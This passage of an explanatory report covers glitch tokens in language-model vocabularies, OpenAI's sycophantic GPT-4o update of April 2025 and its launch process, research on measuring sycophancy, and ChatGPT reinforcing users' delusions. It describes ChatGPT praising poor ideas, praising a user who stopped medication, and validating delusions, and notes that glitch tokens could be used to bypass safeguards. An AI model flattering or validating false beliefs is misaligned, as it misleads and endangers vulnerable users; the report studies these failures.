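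Glitch tokens arise when the developer trains the model on text that differs from the sample used to build the tokenizer. Developers often filter the training text more carefully and may remove lists of usernames or the code behind web shops, but the vocabulary still contains the tokens that came from them.

During training, each error leads to small changes in the embeddings of the tokens the model has just read. A token that never appears in the text gets no such changes, so its embedding keeps its random starting values. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step. At a hypothetical rate of 0.01% per step, an embedding that nothing else changes would keep less than 1% of its length after 50,000 steps. In either case, the model later receives numbers it was never trained to interpret.

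At every step of training, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. A very low score is always right for tokens that never come next, so the model learns to give them one. According to the same commenter, GPT-3 therefore failed to repeat the token both because it could not make sense of it when reading and because it had learned never to write it.

### Tracing the strings

The name " SolidGoldMagikarp" belonged to a user of Reddit, a large discussion site. Another commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* found a page that listed it with TheNitromeFan, Smartstocks, Adinida and RandomRedditorWithNo, all of which are also glitch tokens. These users were regulars in r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upward, one post per number. Another glitch token, " davidjl", probably comes from the user davidjl123, who had made 163,477 posts there (Willison, 2023). A name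 that appears above that many posts can easily be more frequent in a sample than many English words.

Other glitch tokens came from software. " attRot" is an obscure variable in Kerbal Space Program, a game about building spacecraft. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" appears to come from the software behind an online shop. Nobody outside OpenAI has the text the company used to build the vocabulary, so these origins are well-informed guesses.

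Researchers could trace the sources of glitch tokens in StarCoder2, a later open model for writing computer code, because its makers published the text used to build its tokenizer. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found that several of the worst tokens came from a single document that repeated a long string of mock Latin. Another file, which contained solutions to a word game sorted by dialect, had put several Swiss German words into the vocabulary. One repetitive file may therefore be enough to add a string to the vocabulary, even if the string is uncommon on the internet.

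### Gaps in the explanation

Rumbelow and Watkins called their explanation partial, and parts of it remain incomplete. Glitch tokens lay near the average embedding in GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, but in the largest GPT-2 they tended to lie as far from it as possible. The researchers suggested that the tokens' embeddings had barely moved from their starting values and that those values differed between models. They never saw GPT-3's embeddings, so these distances provide little evidence about why GPT-3 produced the strangest answers.

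A lack of training also does not explain why a model writes one strange thing rather than another. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of davinci-instruct-beta's answers contained " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" that the model could repeat without difficulty. They found no sign of this in GPT-2 or GPT-J. The evasions are easier to understand, because "I can't hear you" is a reasonable continuation when the model cannot identify what it has been asked to repeat.

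Some glitch tokens must have appeared in the training data at least occasionally. When a reader asked another GPT-3 model for words associated with " gmaxwell", the list began with "cryptocurrency" and "blockchain". The name belongs to a Bitcoin developer, so the model had learned what the token referred to. For " SolidGoldMagikarp", it listed words such as "disperse", "allocate" and "circulate", which resemble ChatGPT's "distribute" but are unrelated to the Reddit user of that name. Glitch tokens seem to vary in how badly they disrupt a model, and a model may be able to recognize a token without being able to write it.

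Readers also read too much into the answers. The same reader gave the model a list of glitch tokens, described it as a coded language, and asked for a sentence in which the language's inventor described itself. The answer spoke of a powerful being that spread its code across the universe. Someone then suggested trying the prompt with ordinary strings. The reader instead left the list out altogether, and the model still described a sentient being striving to reach its highest potential, so the grand tone had come from the question.

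### The check nobody had a reason to run

OpenAI's testers were very unlikely to come across these tokens by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a glitch token makes up one in every 10 billion tokens that people send to a model, and that the developer's test prompts contain 10 million tokens. The developer would then need about a thousand sets of test prompts that size to expect to see the token once.

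Going through the vocabulary is far easier. Asking the model to repeat each of the 50,257 entries, with one 30-token prompt per entry, takes about 1.5 million tokens, less than a sixth of the invented test set.

Rumbelow and Watkins ran this check with ordinary paid access to GPT-3. They asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens and used a program to discard those the model repeated correctly. A few thousand remained. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to copy these in lists of 50. It failed to copy 374 correctly. They judged 241 of these to be "merely confused", mostly word endings that rarely stand alone, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". They considered the other 133, about 0.26% of the vocabulary, truly strange. They admitted that the boundary between the two groups was a matter of judgment.

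Before February 2023, a developer had little reason to run such a sweep. Test prompts normally cover things that people ask for, and hardly anyone asks a chatbot to repeat "InstoreAndOnline". OpenAI had also used the vocabulary for GPT-2 without obvious trouble. The commenter who explained the mechanism was surprised that OpenAI kept it for GPT-3, because it contained so much junk.

A few enthusiasts already knew that " SolidGoldMagikarp" was odd. In the archived thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), one of them named it as a favorite. A reply dated 2 February, three days before the post appeared, described using it to tell OpenAI's models apart, because text-davinci-002 turned it into "disperse" while ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 wrote "distribute". There is no sign in the thread that they had looked for other tokens like it.

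This case is a user discovery in a looser sense than the Bing Chat case. The public had access to the models for years, and some users ran into the fault, but two researchers working on an unrelated project were the first to recognize how widespread it was. They needed the published embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J to find the suspect tokens. Because GPT-3 shared the vocabulary, they could then try the same strings on it without seeing its internals.

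### The repair of February 2023

By 14 February, nine days after the post, ChatGPT could repeat the strings. Rumbelow noticed the change that morning and concluded that OpenAI had patched the product overnight. The GPT-3 models OpenAI offered to developers still responded abnormally to them. It is unclear how OpenAI fixed ChatGPT, since the researchers inferred the repair only from its answers. The company may have switched to a model with a different vocabulary, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both use a newer one.

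A new vocabulary removes old glitch tokens only if the text sample used to build it lacks the strings that caused them. In June 2023, Willison reported that GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". GPT-4's vocabulary, like the earlier one, apparently had a token for the name.

### Searching for under-trained tokens automatically

Sander Land and Max Bartolo of the AI company Cohere developed a way to find glitch tokens without prompting a model with its whole vocabulary. They called them under-trained tokens, after the cause of the glitches. Their method ranks all tokens by how little training their embeddings seem to have had, then tests the top 2% with prompts.

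The ranking depends on how the model stores its embeddings. Many models use separate embeddings for reading and writing tokens. In these models, weight decay pushes the reading embedding of an unused token toward zero, so the method ranks tokens by the length of that embedding, shortest first.

Other models, including GPT-2, use the same embeddings for both purposes. Training then changes an unused token's embedding at every step, because the model keeps learning not to write it. But it changes all unused tokens in much the same way, so they end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo start from a few tokens that are certainly unused, such as placeholders that a developer has reserved for later. They average the embeddings of these tokens to get a reference u, and then calculate for each token i:

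d_i = 1 − (E_i · u) / (‖E_i‖ ‖u‖)

E_i is the token's embedding, and the fraction is the cosine of the angle between E_i and u. If the two point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and d_i is 0. Tokens with a smaller d_i are more suspicious.

To test a suspected glitch token, the researchers used three prompts repetitive enough that the next token should be easy to predict. One repeated the token's string many times and stopped where it should appear again. They counted the token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1% in all three prompts.

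They checked the shortcut on OLMo v1.7, a model whose training text is public. The shortcut's ranking closely followed how often each token occurred in that text. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 bad ones, and 175 of those (92%) were among the 993 tokens (2%) that the shortcut ranked highest.

Land and Bartolo applied the method to 24 models and found under-trained tokens in every one. The table shows seven of the models, with the share of the vocabulary calculated from their counts.

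| Model | Origin of the vocabulary | Tokens in vocabulary | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| GPT-2 XL | OpenAI's original | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Taken over from GPT-NeoX | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| GPT-J 6B | Taken over from GPT-2 | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | Extended from OpenAI's newer one | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
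| Gemma 2B | Large and multilingual | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Extended from OpenAI's newer one | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

The first four rows are the best evidence for the explanation of glitch tokens. GPT-NeoX and OLMo share a tokenizer, but only GPT-NeoX was trained on the text used to build it, and OLMo has almost 18 times as many bad tokens. GPT-J, which borrowed its vocabulary from GPT-2, also has more bad tokens than GPT-2 XL. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J but was not among the confirmed tokens in GPT-2. Whether a string is a glitch token therefore depends on the model and its training text.

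The counts are minimums, because the researchers tested only the top 2%. For Qwen1.5 32B, 83% of the tested tokens failed, which suggests that many more lay just below the cutoff. Some troublesome tokens also passed because the threshold was strict. Vocabulary size alone does not determine the count, since Gemma 7B has the same vocabulary as Gemma 2B but only 800 confirmed tokens.

For models whose embeddings are not public, Land and Bartolo used prompts instead. They gave each model a list of supposed passwords in computer code and asked it to put each one on its own line, unchanged. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed to repeat many strings, such as "useRalative" and "$PostalCodesNL". They wrote something else and then failed to distinguish it from the original. Some suspected glitch tokens from Claude 2's vocabulary also caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models.

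This test is closer than the insults to the harm glitch tokens can do in practice. Users notice an insult at once, but a program that passes product codes or database fields through a model may store a changed value, and the error can surface much later or never. The researchers also warned that attackers could use such tokens to push a model outside the conditions it was trained for and thereby bypass its safeguards.

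The researchers advised developers to train the tokenizer and the model on similar text, and to search for under-trained tokens after a small trial run, before the expensive training begins. Google's Gemma team released a fix for a related tokenizer fault after the researchers reported it.

Other groups have since built tools to detect glitch tokens, and *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes three. GlitchHunter looks for clusters among the embeddings, much as Rumbelow and Watkins did by accident. GlitchProber detects unusual values in a model's intermediate layers, and GlitchMiner searches for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what to write. All three need access to a model's internal values, so only the developer can use them when those values are secret.

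### GPT-4o's Chinese tokens and gpt-oss

In May 2024, fifteen months after the patch, OpenAI released GPT-4o with a new vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, which included new glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo found several that apparently came from Chinese advertisements, including one for a lottery app. They also found a single Chinese character that seemed to make the model end its answer.

A commenter in the forum thread *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* estimated that about a third of the vocabulary's Chinese tokens were spam. The thread contains two explanations. One is that OpenAI built the vocabulary from uncleaned web text, removed the spam before training the model, and never looked through the vocabulary. The other is that OpenAI deliberately kept the spam tokens so that the model could learn from low-quality pages while the spam affected only tokens that nobody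 needed. The commenter considered the first explanation more likely, and it is also simpler because the same thing happened with GPT-2.

In 2025 OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, which anyone can download to inspect their embeddings. According to OpenAI's document *gpt-oss*, their vocabulary of 201,088 tokens extends the one in GPT-4o and o4-mini with some tokens for formatting conversations. Outsiders could therefore look for likely glitch tokens in an open model and test them on closed ones, as Rumbelow and Watkins had done with GPT-J and GPT-3.

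*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, an analysis from September 2025, did this with GPT-5, which it describes as having the same base vocabulary. Asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a word meaning "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. The model had apparently learned roughly what the token meant but could not write it.

The analysis then asked GPT-5 to translate Chinese tokens, most of them phrases from gambling and adult websites, four times each. Of the 49 tokens in its results, GPT-5 translated 18 correctly every time and never translated another 19 correctly. Anthropic's Claude 4 always translated them correctly, so the phrases themselves were not too difficult. Claude 4 has a different vocabulary and presumably read them in smaller, familiar pieces. The phrases that OpenAI's models recognized tended to appear more often on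 GitHub, a site for sharing code. The analysis concluded from GPT-5's successes that its training text had contained phrases from adult websites.

Many of these Chinese tokens had unusually long embeddings in gpt-oss, although weight decay should shorten the embeddings of unused tokens. A developer who looked only for short embeddings would have missed them. A commenter on the analysis objected that many factors affect an embedding's length and that the argument relied on details of OpenAI's training that the company had not confirmed. The failed translations do not depend on that argument, although each token was tested only four times.

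### Glitch tokens in 2026

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) write in *GlitchPatch* that the glitch-token problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, citing reports by others, including one on OpenAI's developer forum. Their own measurements cover ten open models from companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba.

Tang and colleagues count 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, or 17% of its vocabulary, while Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 in the closely related Llama 3 8B. Most of the gap comes from the definition. *Glitch Tokens* (Raemon and CronoDAS, 2023), an entry in the LessWrong forum's glossary, had already defined glitch tokens by the abnormal output they cause, whatever the reason. Tang and colleagues count a token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. Because a model works with embeddings rather than letters, it can fail to count the characters in a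 word that it otherwise uses correctly.

Some failures under this broad definition still matter to users. In one example, a model described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, it described a game about building forts. The second answer is not bizarre, and a user who did not know the subject would probably believe it.

Tang and colleagues tried to repair glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B by deleting the merges that create them, so that the model receives the smaller pieces instead. This fixed 37% of the glitch tokens but broke almost 10% of the normal ones, because the tokenizer builds some longer words from the glitch tokens. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, for example, it builds "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure". Because Llama has far more normal tokens than glitch tokens, the deletions damaged more of its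 vocabulary (about 8.1%) than they repaired (about 6.3%).

GlitchPatch leaves the merges unchanged, so "Infrastructure" remains a single token. For each known glitch token, it tries different ways of splitting the string into normal tokens and keeps the split with which the model performs best. When the glitch token appears in a user's text, the software replaces it with those pieces before the model reads it. In the researchers' tests across the ten models, this repaired 85% of the glitch tokens on average and broke no normal ones. A company can add GlitchPatch to a finished model without retraining.

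The method changes only the input, so it does not fix the cause, and about 15% of the glitch tokens remained. It also requires a list of the glitch tokens in advance, which Tang and colleagues obtained by testing every entry in each vocabulary.

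## The sycophantic GPT-4o update, April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o changed how ChatGPT talked to almost everyone who used it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version praised poor ideas and agreed with users who were plainly wrong. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two explanations, a short one that week and a longer one on 2 May.

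### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they knew the model was not behaving as they had intended. They changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday 28 April they began rolling the update back over 24 hours to avoid causing new faults.

Users spent the weekend posting examples on social media (Nolan, 2025). One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Another asked about his IQ in a message full of spelling and grammar mistakes. ChatGPT estimated it at 130 to 145 and added that comparing him to most people was almost an insult (VentureBeat, 2025).

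In a more disturbing exchange, a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and left their family, because the family was behind radio signals coming through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." The message came from an account that often criticizes AI, and VentureBeat described the user as pretending to have these delusions. But nothing in the message showed that it was a test, and someone who was really ill could have sent the same one.

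The evidence for the most serious accusation, that ChatGPT endorsed terrorism, is weaker. One user described a series of screenshots as showing this, but VentureBeat quoted only the description, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says that ChatGPT "allegedly" supported terrorist plans.

Many of the published exchanges were jokes or tests, as some of the Bing exchanges had been, but some users described ordinary use. A Reddit user wrote that a friend used to get good advice from ChatGPT about relationship problems, but now it confirmed every negative thought and recommended breaking up. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, two participants had wondered whether they were the only ones to notice a change. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had published little about it, so these users could not easily connect the change with a new version.

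### The version OpenAI restored

Complaints about flattery had started before the April update. On 22 April, two days before the rollout began, *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) reported that users found ChatGPT too eager to please after an update on 27 March.

OpenAI's internal names for the late-March and April versions were GG and HH, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI withdrew HH and went back to GG. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that weekend that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company didn't want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it.

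OpenAI told users that they now had an earlier version with more balanced behavior. That version may well have been more balanced than HH, but users had already criticized it as sycophantic too. OpenAI evidently thought it needed more work, because the company also adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in production, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025). Some people who talked to ChatGPT for hours a day that spring and summer came to serious harm.

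By the April launch, OpenAI had customers' public complaints about the previous version to consider, as well as its testers' unease. There is no record of whether anyone raised the complaints when the company decided to launch.

### How user ratings outweighed candor

OpenAI first attributed the behavior to the system prompt. On Monday 28 April, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that OpenAI had launched the update with a system message that had unintended effects, and had now found an "antidote". By Friday 2 May, OpenAI had traced the main problem to training, which a system prompt can only partly correct.

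The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings can favor agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the problem. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

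An example with invented numbers shows how a new signal can reverse a model's preference. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If ratings carry a share w of the total weight, the candid answer leads by

Δ = 0.3(1 − w) − 0.5w = 0.3 − 0.8w

The candid answer's lead disappears when w, the weight on ratings, reaches 0.375. Above that, training rewards flattery more than candor, even though the primary signal still scores the candid answer higher by the same margin.

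How much the model's behavior then changes depends on the training method. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the developer maximizes the reward but limits how far the model may move from a fixed starting point:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the starting model. KL measures how much π differs from π₀, and β sets the penalty for that difference. If the candid and flattering answers start out equally likely, training makes the candid one exp(Δ/β) times as likely as the flattering one. With β at 0.05, the trained model gives the candid answer 77% of the time when ratings carry 30% of the weight, but 23% of the time when they carry 45%.

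The same arithmetic shows how changes that passed separate tests can fail together. Suppose that adding ratings with a weight of 25% reduces the candid answer's lead from 0.3 to 0.1, and that a second change, such as new training data, halves its lead on the primary signal to 0.15. With either change alone, the candid answer still wins, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would find nothing wrong. With both, its lead is 0.75 × 0.15 − 0.25 × 0.5, or about −0.01, so the flattering answer wins.

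OpenAI has not published its real weights, so outsiders cannot check whether this is what happened. If GG, the March version, was already too flattering, a signal introduced in April cannot be the whole cause. OpenAI may have used ratings in some other form before. Its first post described them as a regular part of how it teaches its models, while the second called the signal an addition. Commenting on the second post, Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had collected them for years.

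*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on chatbots trained for engaging conversation, offers some independent support for blaming the ratings, since it describes similar trouble in another product. The product's developers trained models to predict when a user would give a thumbs-up. They found that users often gave one at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good-night wishes are common, so a chatbot could score well with pleasantries. Users also tended to rate the final answer but not a clarifying question, which favored long answers over useful questions. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using the predictions as a direct reward and used them only as additional scores when choosing among several candidate answers.

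Researchers disagree about whether human preferences are the original source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) rejects that view in its title and measures sycophancy at every released stage of three training pipelines. Even if sycophancy first appears before preference training, the ratings could still have contributed to it in GPT-4o, because OpenAI claimed only that they had amplified it. Another of OpenAI's reward signals later had a stranger side effect, leading GPT-5 models to use goblin metaphors unusually often.

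### The checks before launch

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those that tested behavior. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec already discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as models mirroring users' views and users' emotional reliance on a model, but this work was not yet part of the launch process.

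Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that testing for sycophancy would have been feasible, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI had started work on its own evaluation but had not finished it.

The safety evaluations offered little further protection. A model can call a bad business plan brilliant without breaking any rule about weapons or crime, and a person may ask whether to quit a job or leave a partner without mentioning suicide or health.

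Staff who tested the model by hand came closest to finding the fault, although accounts differ on how close they came. According to OpenAI, none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some felt that the model was slightly off.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning from the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. They write that the team found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in exaggerated language. Three employees told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the team did so before the launch, as the reporters' chronology implies, OpenAI's statement is hard to defend, unless the company meant only that no tester had recorded the problem in the formal review.

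### Why an A/B test rewarded flattery

Engineers had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to some of its users in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from one version, HH, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily when using it, four employees told the New York Times.

These results could not show whether the model was sycophantic, because flattery also wins approval. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a better model has an 80% chance of winning such a test and a model that is only more flattering has a 90% chance. If a developer considers both explanations equally likely beforehand, a win lowers the probability of a real improvement from 50% to 47%. With a larger trial, the developer could measure approval more precisely but still wouldn't know why people approved.

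The training had made this worse, because OpenAI had rewarded the model partly for thumbs-up ratings and then counted the same kind of rating in its trial. A fault in the ratings could therefore affect both the model and the test of it. Return visits, a separate measure, had much the same weakness, since people may also come back to a chatbot because it flatters them.

Users also rate answers within seconds, when praise is pleasant and they have not yet acted on the advice. OpenAI concluded in its first post about the update that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

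The people who complained after the launch may not have been typical of those in the trial. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the outcry to OpenAI's "most vocal users", and the average user may have liked HH throughout. After the release, people could also compare screenshots and see that ChatGPT was calling others exceptional too. A participant in an A/B test sees only their own conversation, where the same compliment may seem deserved.

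Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in November 2023, argued that shaping a model's personality with A/B tests inevitably produces sycophancy, and that Microsoft's Copilot had the same problem (VentureBeat). A/B tests do push models toward sycophancy, but a developer can also have a separate grader score the answers users receive during a test, regardless of whether users like them. OpenAI later did this for GPT-5.

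### The decision to launch

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it. In its 2 May post, OpenAI called this "the wrong call" and admitted that the testers had sensed a blind spot in its other measures.

Even at the time, the case for launching was weaker than the number of favorable results suggests. The offline evaluations did not measure sycophancy, and the A/B test could not distinguish it from quality. The only evidence about sycophancy was the testers' impressions, which were unfavorable. A delay of a few weeks would also have hurt OpenAI far less than the launch did, although the company could not have known that in advance.

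### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

On 2 May, OpenAI committed itself to treating behavior as a reason to block a launch. Its safety review would formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. The company would stop a release on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if the A/B results looked good. It also promised to

- add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process,
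- introduce, in some cases, an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model and comment on it before release,
- give more weight to hands-on testing,
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and
- announce even subtle updates, with an explanation of known limitations.

The first post had also promised users a choice of several default personalities.

OpenAI had a sycophancy evaluation in place by August 2025, when it released GPT-5. According to the GPT-5 system card, the company scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use, and used the scores as a reward signal to train the model to be less sycophantic. It then tested its models on a fixed set of messages that could provoke a sycophantic answer. On this test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering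 scored 0.040.

This result calls for some caution because a model trained to avoid low marks for sycophancy may learn to avoid only what the grader recognizes and keep subtler forms of flattery. OpenAI did not explain how much the training grader differed from the test grader. The early A/B tests provide better evidence. In a random sample of answers to real users, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent for free users and 75% less prevalent for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI called these figures preliminary, but the tests were still a clear improvement on those of April 2025, which had measured only whether people liked the model.

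OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, and *GPT-5.6* (2026), from August, cover later default models of ChatGPT, but neither has a section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the evaluation without publishing the result. The closest published measure is emotional reliance, for which OpenAI created a new evaluation set in October 2025. In the May card, 96.3% of GPT-5.5 Instant's replies in simulated conversations complied with the policy on emotional reliance, compared with 99.5% for its predecessor, a difference that was not statistically significant. This measure does not rule out sycophancy, because a model can avoid encouraging dependence and still overpraise users' work.

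It is harder to check whether OpenAI now blocks launches over behavior, since a model it holds back for this reason may never get a system card. The August 2026 card does describe a launch with conflicting evidence. In simulated conversations about self-harm, acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model because it had found no increase in undesirable replies during trials with real users, and it promised to investigate the discrepancy after launch.

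As in April 2025, a favorable trial outweighed an unfavorable signal. But the 2026 trial checked for bad replies rather than user satisfaction, so it was at least relevant to the concern. OpenAI also published the decline, whereas it had not published its testers' doubts before the GPT-4o launch.

OpenAI has made its updates easier to follow. The August card lists the May and June updates of GPT-5.5 Instant as separate models with their own scores, which would have helped the forum users who had asked for a changelog. Some of them had also asked for an opt-in beta, similar to the alpha phase that OpenAI promised. Neither of the 2026 cards has a section on such a phase.

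By November 2025, users could choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". OpenAI still had commercial reasons to please users. Some users had found GPT-5 cold, and in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

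### How researchers measure sycophancy now

Many tests measure whether a model abandons its answer when the user objects. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) compared how often 17 models reversed their position on a topic. The rates ranged from 5.3% for Google's Gemini-3-Flash to 55.7% for the small open model Mistral-7B, and OpenAI's models averaged 12%. Models that ranked higher on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, reversed their position less often. This suggests that models popular with users don't always give in to them more, but the comparison with LMArena rankings covered only 12 models, and more capable models may be better both at winning votes and at keeping their position.

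*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates two cases in which a model changes its answer. In "unsupported yielding", the model abandons a correct answer after an objection that contains no new information. In "rational updating", it corrects a wrong answer when the user supplies relevant evidence. A model that never changed its answers would have a perfect score on the first measure and the worst possible score on the second. Training only against yielding can therefore make a model less likely to correct its mistakes.

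Models' answers also vary by chance, so some reversals are not caused by the user's objection. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tests 11 models, including GPT-6 Astra, and pairs each conversation with a control that differs only in what the user writes.

These tests would not necessarily detect the flattery of April 2025, because the person with the soggy cereal cafe did not argue with ChatGPT. The ELEPHANT benchmark measures something closer to that behavior. It uses requests for advice, including 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and the community decides who was at fault. In these posts, the community had blamed the writer. Another language model judges whether each answer validates the writer's feelings, avoids direct advice or accepts the writer's view of the situation.

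*FIGS* (2026) objects that ELEPHANT counts warmth as sycophancy. The paper tested this with replies written to be cold. They passed ELEPHANT with low scores on all three measures, but most failed the paper's own check of whether a reply acknowledged the person's feelings to an appropriate degree. A developer who optimized for ELEPHANT alone could end up with a model that is merely unkind. A separate part of ELEPHANT avoids this problem by presenting the same conflict from both sides and counting a model as sycophantic if it tells each party that they are in the right, whatever its tone.

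Results also depend on whether researchers test a model through the ChatGPT website or the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. Most automated tests use the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between the two, so API scores may not reflect what ChatGPT users experience. In its tests of the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o, which provides independent support for OpenAI's own figures.

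OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, as Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported in October 2026. Some users complain that its successors flatter just as much, but a reporter who tried five ways of provoking flattery reached a different conclusion in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*.

Progress across the industry is less clear. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. The increase was statistically reliable but small, and the newest generation was no better than the oldest. This rise and fall within one company's models suggests that sycophancy depends on the developer's choices, contrary to Shear's view that it is inevitable.

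*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more arguments for their position than against it, and on average agreed with and flattered them. It found no significant trend among models released since 2024. This is compatible with the large drop in sycophancy OpenAI measured between GPT-4o and GPT-5, because OpenAI compared two of its own models on messages chosen to provoke bad answers. A developer can remove the most absurd praise while its model still takes the user's side in ordinary conversations.

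## ChatGPT's reinforcement of delusions in long conversations, 2025

In the spring of 2025, some people who spent hours a day with ChatGPT came to believe that they had made a historic discovery, awakened a conscious machine or seen through a simulated world. ChatGPT agreed with them and helped them develop these ideas. The press soon called this "AI psychosis", which is not a medical diagnosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, which are false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them. According to Michigan Public (2026), people use the related term "AI delusions" for both breaks with reality and unhealthy attachments to a chatbot.

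Users noticed the flattery of the April 2025 update within a weekend, but the reinforcement of delusions took months to surface. People who believe a chatbot's revelations don't see a problem to report, so many early complaints came from relatives or from users who had already recovered.

### From the first emails to the press

OpenAI received its first direct warning in March 2025, when Sam Altman and other leaders got a wave of emails from people who wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails "got it on our radar" as new behavior. Also in March, a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that her son had suffered a "delusional breakdown" and that ChatGPT had told him to stop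 taking his medication. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts seven such complaints to the agency about chatbots.

OpenAI's investigators searched production traffic for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for psychological distress, so the company could not tell how common these conversations were.

OpenAI had some reason to expect that its technology could harm users. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, found that it sometimes gave disturbing answers to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She later said the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In the fall of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analyzed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and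 social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

The problem became public around the beginning of May 2025, when a 27-year-old teacher started a Reddit thread titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis" about her partner, who believed that ChatGPT gave him the answers to the universe. Others replied with similar stories about their relatives, which Rolling Stone reported on 4 May in an article quoted by Mind Matters. On 13 June, the New York Times published the story of Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan. According to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), he had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before he began discussing with it in May whether the world is a simulation.

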